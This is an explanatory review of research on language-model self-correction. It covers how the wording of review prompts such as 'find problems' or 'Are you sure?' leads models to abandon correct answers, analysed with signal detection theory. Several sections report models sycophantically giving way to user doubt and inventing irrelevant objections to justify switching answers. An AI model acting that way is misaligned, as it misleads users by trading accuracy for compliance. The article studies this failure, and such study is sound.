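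One of their examples shows how the wording can matter. Asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, a model correctly chose "field". When told to find problems, it made the true but irrelevant objection that snakes also live in forests and near water, and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When the prompt said "verify whether" instead, the model considered the same fact, noted that the question specifies tall grass, and kept "field". Models could also decline to find problems. When one was asked to find problems with a correct calculation of a teacher's salary, it replied that there didn't appear to be any, and repeated its answer even after the instruction to improve it.

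The main experiment tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on six benchmarks: CommonSenseQA, GSM8K, two subjects from MMLU, HotpotQA with its supporting documents, a BIG-Bench task of judging whether sports scenarios are feasible, and SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Dancheng Liu and colleagues then tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5, another open-weight model, on GSM8K, MMLU and SVAMP. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The Llama average leaves out GSM8K.

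| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Is it correct?" | "Verify whether" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74.84 | 69.07 | 73.50 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.09 | 80.52 | 86.66 | 89.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 71.78 | 74.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 55.75 | 56.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.61 | 80.36 | 80.78 | 81.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.57 | 82.88 | 84.90 | 85.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.67 | 82.83 | 83.34 | 85.35 |

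The "find problems" prompt lowered the accuracy of the GPT models and Llama by 6 to 12 points on average. With "verify whether", all seven models were more accurate than in their first answers, some only slightly. For the four main models, accuracy rose in 22 of the 23 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in one. Several of these gains were tiny. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 and Llama each answered just one more question correctly out of 1,221.

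Under "find problems", accuracy fell most on the sports task, from 90.86% to 56.85% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 83.25% to 50.76%, about chance for a yes-or-no question, for GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 improved slightly under all three sets of prompts.

Dancheng Liu and colleagues explain why such a prompt should lower accuracy with a simple model. Suppose that it makes a model switch a share s of its answers at random, whether they are right or wrong. Let a be the initial accuracy and k the number of options. Any switch away from a right answer lands on a wrong one, so the model loses s × a. A switch away from a wrong answer finds the right one only once in k − 1 tries, so the model gains s × (1 − a)/(k − 1). The change in accuracy is therefore

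**s × [(1 − a)/(k − 1) − a]**

This is negative whenever a is greater than 1/k, that is, when the model initially did better than guessing. On this account, GPT-4-Turbo's losses would mean that it switched about 42% of its sports answers but only 13% of its CommonSenseQA answers. The formula doesn't explain why the model would switch three times as often on one task as on the other. It also assumes that the switches are random, but whether the model is detecting mistakes or just complying with the request is the question in dispute.

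### The models that did not lose

Mistral-7B and two of the Qwen models scored higher after review than before it, even when told to find problems. Mistral gained 0.8 points on average, and on MMLU it scored higher with "find problems" (48.48%) than with "verify whether" (44.88%). Only 44.04% of its first answers on MMLU were correct, and a model that is often wrong has fewer correct answers to change when it reviews its work.

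Qwen 2.5 14B gained 9.2 points under "find problems", but its first answers were suspiciously poor. It scored 74.53% on GSM8K, while the much smaller 3B version scored 85.22%. After review, the 14B model scored about 86% or more under all three sets. Something other than the difficulty of the problems probably lowered its first score, such as the format of its replies, and any second attempt would then have recovered much of the loss. This exception is therefore weak evidence of how the model responds to a request for faults. The 7B version gained 1.3 points overall, but it rose on GSM8K and fell by five points on MMLU.

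Dancheng Liu and colleagues found that the "find problems" prompt hurt the GPT models on HotpotQA but not Llama or Mistral. They suggest that OpenAI's further training on human feedback may have made its models more sensitive to the prompt. This can't fully explain the results, because Llama lost 11.7 points on average, more than either GPT model.

### What else differed between the sets

The "find problems" set differs from the other two in both its review prompt and its revision prompt, so its losses might come from either or both. Its revision prompt presupposes that the model found problems and tells it to improve its answer, while the other sets ask for an answer to the original question. "Is it correct?" and "verify whether" share a revision prompt, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the review prompt. "Verify whether" scored higher by 2.4 points for GPT-3.5, 3.0 for GPT-4-Turbo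 and Llama, and 0.3 for Mistral.

The gaps are larger between "find problems" and "is it correct?", where both prompts change: 4.4 points for GPT-3.5, 6.1 for GPT-4-Turbo and 9.7 for Llama. Perhaps asking the model to improve its answer on the basis of "the problems you found" causes much of the harm. That would fit with the Llama-3 results, in which "What's the problem" did relatively little harm when the model was then asked only for a final decision. Crossing the prompts could test this, for example by following "find problems" with a plain request for an answer, and "verify whether" with the instruction to improve. Neither group ran this experiment.

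The 2024 experiments with the three sets also have no error bars, which Dancheng Liu and colleagues attribute to cost. They report that the four main models' average gains under "verify whether" are statistically significant, based on the number of answers that changed, but this test doesn't capture how much results vary between runs. They note that GPT-4's answers vary a lot even at temperature zero, and their appendix gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. Under "find problems", GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 66.34% on CommonSenseQA in the main results, and from 75.68% to 68.06% in another set of runs with the same prompts and temperature. The final scores differ by 1.7 points, which is more than any of the four main models gained on average under "verify whether". The losses of 6 to 12 points under "find problems" are much larger than that difference.

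GPT-4-Turbo's results on CommonSenseQA are the most worrying, because two sets of results at temperature zero are hard to reconcile. In the main results, accuracy fell from 84.11% to 73.55% under "find problems", a net loss of about 129 correct answers out of 1,221 questions. In the appendix, which covers only the first 200 questions, accuracy was 81% both before and after review. If both sets came from the same run, the entire net loss occurred in the other 1,021 questions, which is unlikely unless the early questions are unusual. Separate runs with different outcomes seem more probable. At six higher temperatures, the same prompts lowered accuracy on those 200 questions every time, by at least four points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

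GPT-4-Turbo's average also needs adjusting. The averages weight each benchmark by its number of questions, and GSM8K is weighted by 1,319 even though GPT-4-Turbo answered only 200 of them. Weighting it by 200 makes the model's average loss under "find problems" about 10 points instead of 8.6.

Dancheng Liu and colleagues also tested a review prompt that changed only the order of the reply. GPT-3.5 tended to say whether its answer was right before giving its reasons. When they added an instruction to the "verify whether" prompt to give the reasoning first, final accuracy on CommonSenseQA was 76.49%, compared with 76.00% without it. When the first answer came without any reasoning, a prompt that asked for analysis before the verdict gave 75.92%, compared with 74.77% for the usual wording. These differences amount to 6 and 14 questions, too few to settle whether the order matters given how much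 the runs vary, though both favor putting the reasoning first.

### Newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In the closest later test, Zhang (2026) gave 11 models five different revision instructions on BoolQ, with the first answers held fixed, and average accuracy fell under all five. A brief search found no replication on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that self-reflection produced almost no gain for any of five models on MalAlgoQA, a task with objectively right answers, but that result doesn't show whether the wording of the prompt mattered. The effects measured in 2024 may therefore differ in size for current models, and whether they go in the same direction for reasoning models is an open question.

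## Detecting mistakes or complying with the request

When a review prompt that mentions faults makes a model abandon more correct answers, the model may be checking more strictly, or it may be supplying the fault that the prompt calls for. A model that detects mistakes should change its wrong answers far more often than its right ones, whereas one that complies with the request should change both at similar rates, because the request is the same whatever the answer. "Complying" here describes only that pattern, not the model's motive.

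### The compliance argument

The case for compliance has four premises:

1. The model reviews the same answers under both prompts.
2. Neither prompt adds evidence about whether an answer is right.
3. The two procedures differ only in their wording.
4. The wording that asks for faults makes changes more common among right and wrong answers alike.

The conclusion is that the extra changes come from the wording and not from faults in the answers.

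The first premise holds for the 2024 experiments. In Dancheng Liu and colleagues' counts for CommonSenseQA, for example, GPT-3.5 starts with 927 right answers and 294 wrong ones under all three sets of prompts. The third premise also holds if "wording" includes the revision prompt as well.

The second premise is easier to dispute. The experimenters sent the same prompt whether the answer was right or wrong, so the prompt gave no information about whether the answer was correct. But nothing in the model's input showed this, and the model could reasonably treat the request as a reason to doubt its answer.

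The first three premises show only that the wording caused the extra changes, which would also be true if it had made the model check more carefully and catch more real mistakes. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, where "alike" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model changes both right and wrong answers more often, or that both rates rise by the same amount. Only the second would show that the model changes answers without regard to whether they are right.

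### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily the judge reports finding one of them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show why this distinction matters for language models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. Two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to use a software tool. But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

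Signal detection theory can be applied to a review by treating the model as the judge and a wrong answer as the thing to detect. The theory assumes that each answer gives the model some amount of apparent evidence of a fault, and that wrong answers give more on average. The amounts vary, so those for right and wrong answers overlap. The model objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

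Let H be the share of wrong answers that the judge objects to (the hit rate), and F the share of right answers that it objects to (the false-alarm rate). If the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution with the same spread, then

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge objects to right and wrong answers equally often. With a d′ of 1 and a threshold at the midpoint, the judge would classify 69% of each kind of answer correctly. A higher c means the judge needs more evidence before it objects.

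By these formulas, both rates can rise without any change in the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a good judge with a d′ of 2 lowers its criterion from 1 to 0, it objects to 84% of wrong answers instead of 50%, and to 16% of right answers instead of 2%. In a revision of their paper, Fengyuan Liu's group found that, across prompts, the rates at which models changed right and wrong GSM8K answers were strongly correlated. They took this as a sign that models cannot reliably tell the two apart. But any judge, even a very good one, would produce such a correlation if its criterion moved while its sensitivity stayed fixed.

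### One model, two questions

Fengyuan Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B two role prompts, one asking it to "check if the answer is wrong" and the other to "verify if the answer is correct", and published how often it objected to its wrong and right answers under each. With the first prompt, the model objected to 37.3% of its wrong answers and 17.0% of its right ones on MMLU. Since z(0.373) is −0.32 and z(0.170) is −0.95, d′ is 0.63 and c is 0.64. The table gives the same calculation for all three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues did not compute d′ or c themselves.

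| Benchmark | Prompt | Objections to wrong answers | Objections to right answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | "Check if wrong" | 37.3% | 17.0% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| | "Verify if correct" | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| GSM8K | "Check if wrong" | 39.7% | 24.6% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| | "Verify if correct" | 5.0% | 1.4% | 0.55 | 1.92 |
| CommonSenseQA | "Check if wrong" | 33.2% | 12.7% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
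| | "Verify if correct" | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.65 | 2.42 |

The published column labeled "wrong to wrong" must show the share of wrong answers that the model did not object to, as the paper's text also implies. If it showed the share that stayed wrong after review, accuracy on MMLU after the check for mistakes would be 66.6%, but it was 59.9%. On MMLU, only about half of the objections to wrong answers led to the right answer.

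Changing the prompt moved the criterion by 1.4 to 1.6 units on every benchmark. Sensitivity changed by at most 0.4, and was higher for "verify" on two benchmarks and lower on the third. By this measure, the wording mainly changed how readily Llama-3 objected. Even when it looked for mistakes, it left more than 60% of its wrong answers alone.

The sensitivities for "verify" are rough, because rates near zero are based on very few answers. The 0.3% on MMLU is about two objections among 641 right answers. With one objection d′ would have been 1.2, and with four it would have been 0.75. The higher sensitivity for "verify" on MMLU may therefore be due to chance. The large shift in the criterion is not due to chance, since objections to right answers rose from about two to about 109.

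Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones is slightly too strong for their data. A model that couldn't would have a d′ of zero, but Llama-3 objected to wrong answers more often than to right ones under both prompts and on every benchmark. Its ability to tell them apart was weak, though, and there were more right answers than wrong ones to object to.

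A change in the criterion also has several possible causes. Dong and colleagues note that the criterion reflects every bias in the response, including a preference for a particular word. They asked models whether using a tool was wise, then whether it was a mistake. Four of 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred to answer "No". The other twelve remained reluctant after an adjustment for this preference. A similar preference could explain some of the difference between asking whether an answer is wrong and asking whether it is correct.

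A sensible judge might also lower its criterion when it expects errors. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, so a judge who expects most answers to be wrong should object on less evidence. A model that reads "find the mistakes" as a hint that there are some would be making that adjustment. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that models respond much more strongly to a stated base rate after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The average shift in their judgments of texts was 0.18 to 1.40 log-odds before post-training and, in five of the six models, 3.67 to 10.93 afterwards. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, barely changed.

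The same study tested the theory's central assumption, that such manipulations change the criterion but not sensitivity, and found that it held only approximately. Small differences in d′ between two prompts are therefore weak evidence that a model's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones has changed.

### Are the extra changes random?

With their random-switching model, Dancheng Liu and colleagues went further than claiming that the wording lowers the criterion for changing an answer. They argued that the extra changes fall on answers the language model would have kept under a fair prompt, so the changes can't depend on correctness and must be random.

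That argument is circular. A judge that lowers its threshold for changing answers also changes some that it would otherwise have kept, but it picks the ones that look most doubtful. Changing answers at random would alter the same share of right and wrong answers, whereas a lower threshold would alter a larger share of the wrong ones, as long as the judge has some ability to tell them apart.

An appendix by Dancheng Liu and colleagues gives the counts needed to test this. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the "verify whether" set, which they consider fair, and the second is for the "find problems" set. The last column gives the number of wrong answers that became right. Subtracting it from the column before it gives the number of wrong answers that changed to another wrong answer.

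| Model | Benchmark | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 11 → 149 of 927 | 29 → 75 of 294 | 12 → 32 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 0 → 16 of 162 | 9 → 18 of 38 | 7 → 16 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonSenseQA | 3 → 31 of 806 | 23 → 85 of 415 | 11 → 41 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 0 → 9 of 1,024 | 12 → 44 of 295 | 4 → 17 |
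| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 2 → 14 of 189 | 5 → 8 of 11 | 3 → 4 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 11 → 47 of 617 | 133 → 275 of 702 | 26 → 51 |

The percentages and sensitivities that follow come from these counts and do not appear in the paper.

GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA fits the random model well. Changing the prompt from "verify whether" to "find problems" raised the share of right answers that it changed from 1.2% to 16.1% (14.9 points) and the share of wrong answers that it changed from 9.9% to 25.5% (15.6 points). The random model requires measuring the net extra changes as a share of the answers that GPT-3.5 had kept under "verify whether", which gives 15.1% for right answers and 17.4% for wrong ones. Chance alone could easily produce that gap.

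A lower criterion alone would not have produced this result. Under "verify whether", GPT-3.5 had a d′ of about 0.97. If it had kept that sensitivity while changing 16.1% of its right answers, it would have changed about 145 of its 294 wrong answers. It changed only 75, and its d′ fell to 0.33. The estimate of 0.97 depends on only 11 changed right answers, but even if GPT-3.5 usually changed 18, a lower criterion would have led it to change about 120 wrong answers. GPT-3.5 seems to have chosen the extra answers to change with almost no regard to whether they were right, as the compliance argument claims.

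GPT-3.5's new answers were less random. With five options, a random switch away from a wrong answer would be right a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer in 32 of 75 cases (43%), and its rate with the "verify whether" prompt was almost the same, at 12 of 29 (41%). A model can be fairly good at picking the second most likely answer without having detected an error in its first.

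The fairer wording of the "verify whether" set removed nearly all of the harmful flips, but it did not make GPT-3.5 good at finding its mistakes, either. The model corrected 12 answers and made 11 correct ones wrong, a net gain of one.

Mistral-7B doesn't fit the random model. On CommonSenseQA, "find problems" raised the share of wrong answers it changed by 14.9 points, but the share of right answers it changed by only 3.5 points. It changed 116 answers instead of 26, and most of the extra changes were to wrong answers, although Dancheng Liu and colleagues suggest that it was robust to the biased prompt and made almost no extra changes. Its results look much more like the effect of a lower criterion. On GSM8K, its sensitivity was 1.22 with "verify whether" and 1.16 with "find problems", while its criterion, c, fell from 1.49 to 0.85.

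GPT-4-Turbo is somewhere in between. The evidence is thin, because the counts cover only 200 questions per benchmark and the CommonSenseQA run is the one that conflicts with the full set. On CommonSenseQA, the rate at which the model changed its answers rose by 9.9 points for right answers and 23.7 points for wrong ones, so the extra changes were not indiscriminate. When GPT-4-Turbo changed a wrong answer, it found the right one 16 times out of 18.

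The model's sensitivity (d′) under "verify whether" can't be computed directly, because the model changed no right answers and z(0) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of objections and 1 to each total number of answers. This gives a d′ of about 2.0 with "verify whether" and 1.2 with "find problems", but the first figure depends heavily on the correction.

On GSM8K, all three models were more selective in changing wrong answers. For GPT-3.5, the share of wrong answers that changed rose by 10.8 points, compared with 0.9 points for right ones. With the same "find problems" instructions, its changes were nearly random on common-sense questions but fairly selective on arithmetic. One plausible reason is that a model can redo a sum, whereas it can nearly always find an objection to an everyday answer. However, selective changes don't prove that a model detected its mistakes.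 A model that simply works out a sum again will tend to repeat a right answer and get a different result where it had gone wrong, without noticing a mistake.

### How an objection becomes a premise

The snake transcript published by Dancheng Liu and colleagues shows how a request for problems can lead to a wrong answer even when the model finds no problems that matter. The model made the irrelevant objection that snakes also live in forests and near water. It still ended its review by saying that the answer should be "field", and added that this was "not the only possible location".

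The next prompt asked the model to improve its answer based on "the problems you found". The model listed fields, forests and tropical forests as places where snakes live, and chose "tropical forest" because it was "one of the possible locations". It had remarked that a field was not the only possibility, and it now treated that remark as a reason to choose a different place. This meant replacing the original question, where one finds a snake in tall grass, with the easier question of where snakes can live. A field is also a correct answer to the easier question, so the remark was no reason to prefer the forest.

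The model therefore switched its answer during the revision, after the review had upheld it. To do so, it only had to write something that could pass for a problem and then follow an instruction that treated it as one, without having to judge its answer wrong.

An irrelevant objection does not always have this effect. In another transcript, the model was asked where one finds the most leaves and correctly answered "forest". Told to find problems with this answer, it objected that a large, old compost pile might hold as many leaves and that the word "ground" was vague. It then weighed and rejected these objections, and kept its answer when it revised. In the snake transcript, the model left its objection unanswered. This may explain why the outcomes differed, but two transcripts are too few to be sure.

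### Finding an error and fixing one

If models respond to the request more than to their mistakes, one reason may be that they are poor at finding mistakes. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. They had Google's PaLM 2 write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of problem, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. They then marked the first mistake in each solution, if there was one. Human annotators did this for four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly without any special expertise.

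Five models then had to name the step with the first mistake or say there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time. To test correction, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake, had it rewrite that step differently, and let it continue from there. Depending on the task, 18% to 44% of the wrong answers became right, and 0% to 11% of the right answers became wrong. When the model rewrote a step chosen at random, it corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers.

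Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding the mistake is the main bottleneck. Their corrections also made some right answers wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer, and rewriting it can change that answer. On the task with swapped objects, they calculated that the procedure would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. Most tasks had only about 45 solutions with right answers, so the losses are uncertain.

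Tyen and colleagues also tried three ways of asking for the mistake. The model could judge the whole solution at once, give a yes or no for each step, or reason at length about each step. On word sorting, GPT-4 correctly reported no mistake in 88% of the mistake-free solutions with the first method, 82% with the second and 59% with the third. The researchers suggest that every extra judgment is another chance to report a mistake. If a model wrongly objects to each sound step independently with probability p, the chance that it objects at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% error rate and 12 steps, about the length of these solutions, the chance is 46%.

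All of these models are from 2023, and later ones can be much better at detection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the models could always see the reviews that exposed the violation. They rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations and named the broken requirement in 98% of these cases.

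The models still often rejected correct recommendations. Chen and colleagues varied how much detail each recommendation gave about the steps taken to check it. The added detail contained no new evidence, yet it raised the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight models, and the two Claude models' rejection rates barely changed. A model that is good at detecting mistakes can therefore still change how readily it rejects a recommendation.

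Their models were reviewing another system's work, so the result doesn't transfer directly to self-review. The models also didn't comply in the sense at issue here, because the added text argued that the recommendation was right and the models became more suspicious of the recommendation. Text that contains no evidence can move the criterion against its own suggestion as well as toward it.

### Does a stricter search find real errors?

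The main objection to the compliance argument is that asking for problems may make a model search harder, which should catch real mistakes as well as raise false alarms. More scrutiny can improve detection, but not reliably. In tests by Tyen and colleagues, GPT-4 located 92% of the mistakes in the swapped-objects problems when it reasoned at length about each step, up from 59% when it judged the whole solution at once. Its success rate on mistake-free solutions hardly changed, falling from 82.5% to 80%. On word sorting, the longer check raised many more false alarms and located about as many mistakes as the quick one.

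The test for review prompts is the number of helpful flips. In all six rows of Dancheng Liu and colleagues' counts, the "find problems" set led to more corrected answers than "verify whether" did, so the objection is right that it repairs some real errors. The question is how many right answers it spoils in exchange:

| Model | Benchmark | Extra answers corrected | Extra answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
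| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 20 | 138 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 9 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonSenseQA | 30 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 1 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 25 | 36 |

Asking for problems increased the number of correct answers in two of the six cases, by two in one and four in the other. In the other four cases, it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. The net result depends partly on how many first answers were wrong, and GPT-4-Turbo had only 11 wrong answers to correct on GSM8K. But this can't fully explain the result for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where it had 294 wrong answers and corrected only 20 more of them.

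Not all of these corrections reflect a better search for mistakes. If GPT-3.5 chose which extra answers to change on CommonSenseQA almost at random, some of them would still have been wrong, and its second choices were good enough to correct some of those. The evidence for a better search is stronger for Mistral, because most of the extra answers it changed were wrong.

Fengyuan Liu and colleagues' four pairs of prompts give a similar result for Llama-3 8B. They published each prompt's harm rate and final accuracy, from which the number of corrected answers can be calculated. Of the 356 answers that were wrong at first, the model corrected about 56 after "What's the problem with the response below?" and 40 after "Verify that the response below is correct". The first wording corrected 16 more, but it also spoiled 73 more answers that had been right. Asking whether the response was "wrong or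 not" instead of "correct or not" corrected 6 more and spoiled 68 more. Adding "to identify any errors" to a request had the best result, with about 22 more corrected and 33 more spoiled. "Critique" corrected slightly fewer than "appraise" and spoiled more.

Zhang's more recent BoolQ experiment points the same way. More forceful instructions to switch increased harmful flips more than helpful ones, and accuracy fell least with the neutral instruction. BoolQ questions are yes-or-no, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it, and the extra harm came from changing too many right answers. Models get most BoolQ questions right at first, so this could happen even if they changed wrong answers at a somewhat higher rate. The result is therefore evidence against a stricter search for mistakes, but it doesn't show that the changes were random.

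## Other reasons a model changes a correct answer

A model can change a correct answer for reasons unrelated to whether the review prompt presupposes an error. Its output may vary from run to run, so its second answer may differ by chance. It may respond to the review prompt as it would to a user who disagrees. Its first answer may have been only slightly more probable than the alternative. Models also treat text in their own replies differently from text in the user's message.

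### Sampling noise

At higher temperatures, a model more often picks a word other than the most probable one, so two reviews of the same answer can reach opposite verdicts by chance.

Dancheng Liu and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on CommonSenseQA with their "verify whether" prompts. As they raised the temperature from 0 to 1.0, GPT-3.5's harmful flips rose from 11 to 50 and its helpful flips from 12 to 27. Its harm rate rose from 1.2% to 5.5% with the same prompt wording. In a second run, they kept the first answers from temperature 0 and raised the temperature only for the review and revision. GPT-3.5 then lost 2.4 points of accuracy at 1.0 and 3.5 points at 1.5.

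Sampling noise did less damage than wording. At temperature 0, the "find problems" prompts caused 149 harmful flips, three times as many as the fairer prompts caused at 1.0. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 increased the loss under "find problems" only from 7.6 to 8.8 points. Huang and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 lose 37.7 points on the same benchmark with the same pair of prompts. They used a non-zero temperature, but that seems to explain only a point or two of the loss. Some other difference, perhaps the version of GPT-3.5, must account for the rest.

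Temperature had little effect on the other two models. Between 0 and 1.0, GPT-4-Turbo's harmful flips rose from none to two on 200 questions, and Mistral-7B's fell from three to one on the full set. Dancheng Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4-Turbo's stability to the fact that it gave its reasons before saying whether the answer was right, whereas GPT-3.5 usually gave them afterward.

Their argument treats the verdict as a choice between "yes, the answer is right" and "no". Let α be the probability of "yes" at temperature 1. At temperature T, the probability becomes

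**p = α^(1/T) / [α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T)]**

If α is 0.8, the model says "no" 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 20% at 1.0 and 28% at 1.5. If α is 0.99, it says "no" only 1% of the time at 1.0 and 4% at 1.5. A model that gives its verdict first has to judge the answer before writing any analysis, so α is likely to be closer to 0.5, and temperature has more effect than it does when α is near 0 or 1. The model then has to justify a verdict it may have chosen by chance. A model that reasons first only has to state the verdict its reasoning implies, so α is close to 0 or 1.

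This argument is weaker because the reasons are random too. At a high temperature, a model may write a favourable analysis in one run and an unfavourable one in the next, and each verdict will almost certainly match its analysis. Putting the verdict last makes the final step stable, but it makes the whole review more stable only if the reasoning tends to reach the same conclusion each time. The evidence that it does is a comparison between two models that differ in many other ways. As described earlier, asking GPT-3.5 to put its reasons first changed its final score by only a few questions.

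### Pushback from a user

A review prompt usually arrives as a message from the user, and models tend to give way to users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called *sycophancy*. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested this in the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered classification questions and then received a challenge such as "Are you sure?" On average the models changed 46% of their answers, and all ten became less accurate. "Are you sure?" expresses doubt without presupposing a mistake, and that was enough to make models change their answers.

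*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Qingjie Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of challenge on newer models, using the 3,270 yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. Its results date from February 2025. A user who writes "You are wrong" makes a claim and might know the answer, whereas "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer" is only an instruction, so a model can refuse it but has no claim to dispute.

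The table gives harm rates in per cent. The first three challenges each ended with "Think and answer again." The last was the open review prompt by Huang and colleagues, followed by the instruction to improve the answer.

| Model | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong." | "I think the answer should be" the opposite | Report problems, then improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13.2 | 24.3 | 13.1 | 23.3 |
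| o1-mini | 15.6 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.0 | 23.8 | 26.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8 | 67.3 | 93.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.2 | 58.4 | 93.6 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 27.3 | 49.6 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 10.8 | 17.0 | 27.8 |

"You are wrong" did less harm than "Are you sure?" for four of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose harm rate was less than half as high. On a yes-or-no question, "You are wrong" and "I think the answer should be no" give the same information to a model that answered yes. Yet naming the answer raised the two Llama models' harm rates to about 94% and nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3's. These models seem to have adopted the answer the prompt named, whatever they would have concluded from being told only that theirs was wrong.

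The instruction to improve an answer, which assumes the answer has problems, did more harm than the claim "You are wrong" for four models and less for the other four. The largest gap was for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which gave up 27.8% of its right answers when told to improve them and 10.8% when told it was wrong. A model can therefore resist a user's claim and still follow an instruction that assumes the same thing. However, the instruction came after a written review and the claim did not, so writing the review may have led R1 to give up its answers.

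The two pressures can also add up. GPT-3.5's harm rate was 61.5% when the user suggested the opposite answer and then asked for problems and an improvement, compared with 26.4% for the suggestion alone and 39.3% for the review alone.

Sampling noise probably had little effect on these figures. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) state in an earlier version of the paper that they set the temperature to 0, although that version did not include the DeepSeek models. In the newer version, Qingjie Zhang and colleagues warn that their results may already be out of date. After OpenAI said it was working on sycophancy, they tried a few questions by hand on the updated GPT-4o and found that it changed its answers less readily.

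### Instability inside the model

A model might also change its answer because it never had a firm one, but this can't fully explain how often GPT-3.5 switched when Qingjie Zhang and colleagues asked it "Are you sure?" ten times in a row. It changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. A model that tossed a coin each round to decide whether to switch would switch that often on only about 17% of them. GPT-3.5 behaved as if each repetition called for a different answer.

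The group then examined the internal processing of three Llama models. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and a tool called the *tuned lens* estimates, for each layer, which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The group used it to track the correct answer's lead over the incorrect one from layer to layer. When a model first answered a question, the lead usually grew in the later layers. After "Are you sure?", it could stay near zero or reverse. The internal answer changed with an average frequency of 14.1% during the review, compared with 8.3% during the first answer.

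Qingjie Zhang and colleagues also compared the internal effects of "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" on Llama-3-8B, using a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The two challenges differed by 0.0186, while "Are you sure?" and the first answer differed by 0.1074. The researchers conclude that asking this model whether it is sure amounts to implying that it is wrong. Its harm rates under the two challenges, 58.2% and 58.4%, are consistent with this conclusion. But both challenges ended with the same instruction to think and answer again, which could account for much of the similarity. A harmless follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer in capital letters, would have shown how much of the effect came from the doubt.

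### What the prompt contributes, and two remedies

For models whose internal states are not public, the group measured how much each part of the conversation contributed to the final answer. Their method, called PACT, deletes a word or passage and checks how the probability of the model's answer changes:

**PACT = log-probability of the answer without the passage − log-probability with it**

As printed, the formula gives a negative score to a passage that supports the answer, because deleting the passage makes the answer less likely. Supporting passages have positive scores in the worked examples, so the formula's two terms are presumably in the wrong order.

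When a model had given up a correct answer, the review prompt was most often the passage that contributed most to the new answer. When the model had kept its answer, its first answer was never the largest contributor to the final one, even though they were the same. The group calls the first result *prompt bias* and links it to an older finding that models favour material near the end of their input. The result is less informative than it seems, because the model had answered correctly from the question alone, so something that came later must have caused the change, and the review prompt was the obvious candidate. PACT confirms this but doesn't show whether the prompt's doubt, its wording or merely its position at the end was responsible.

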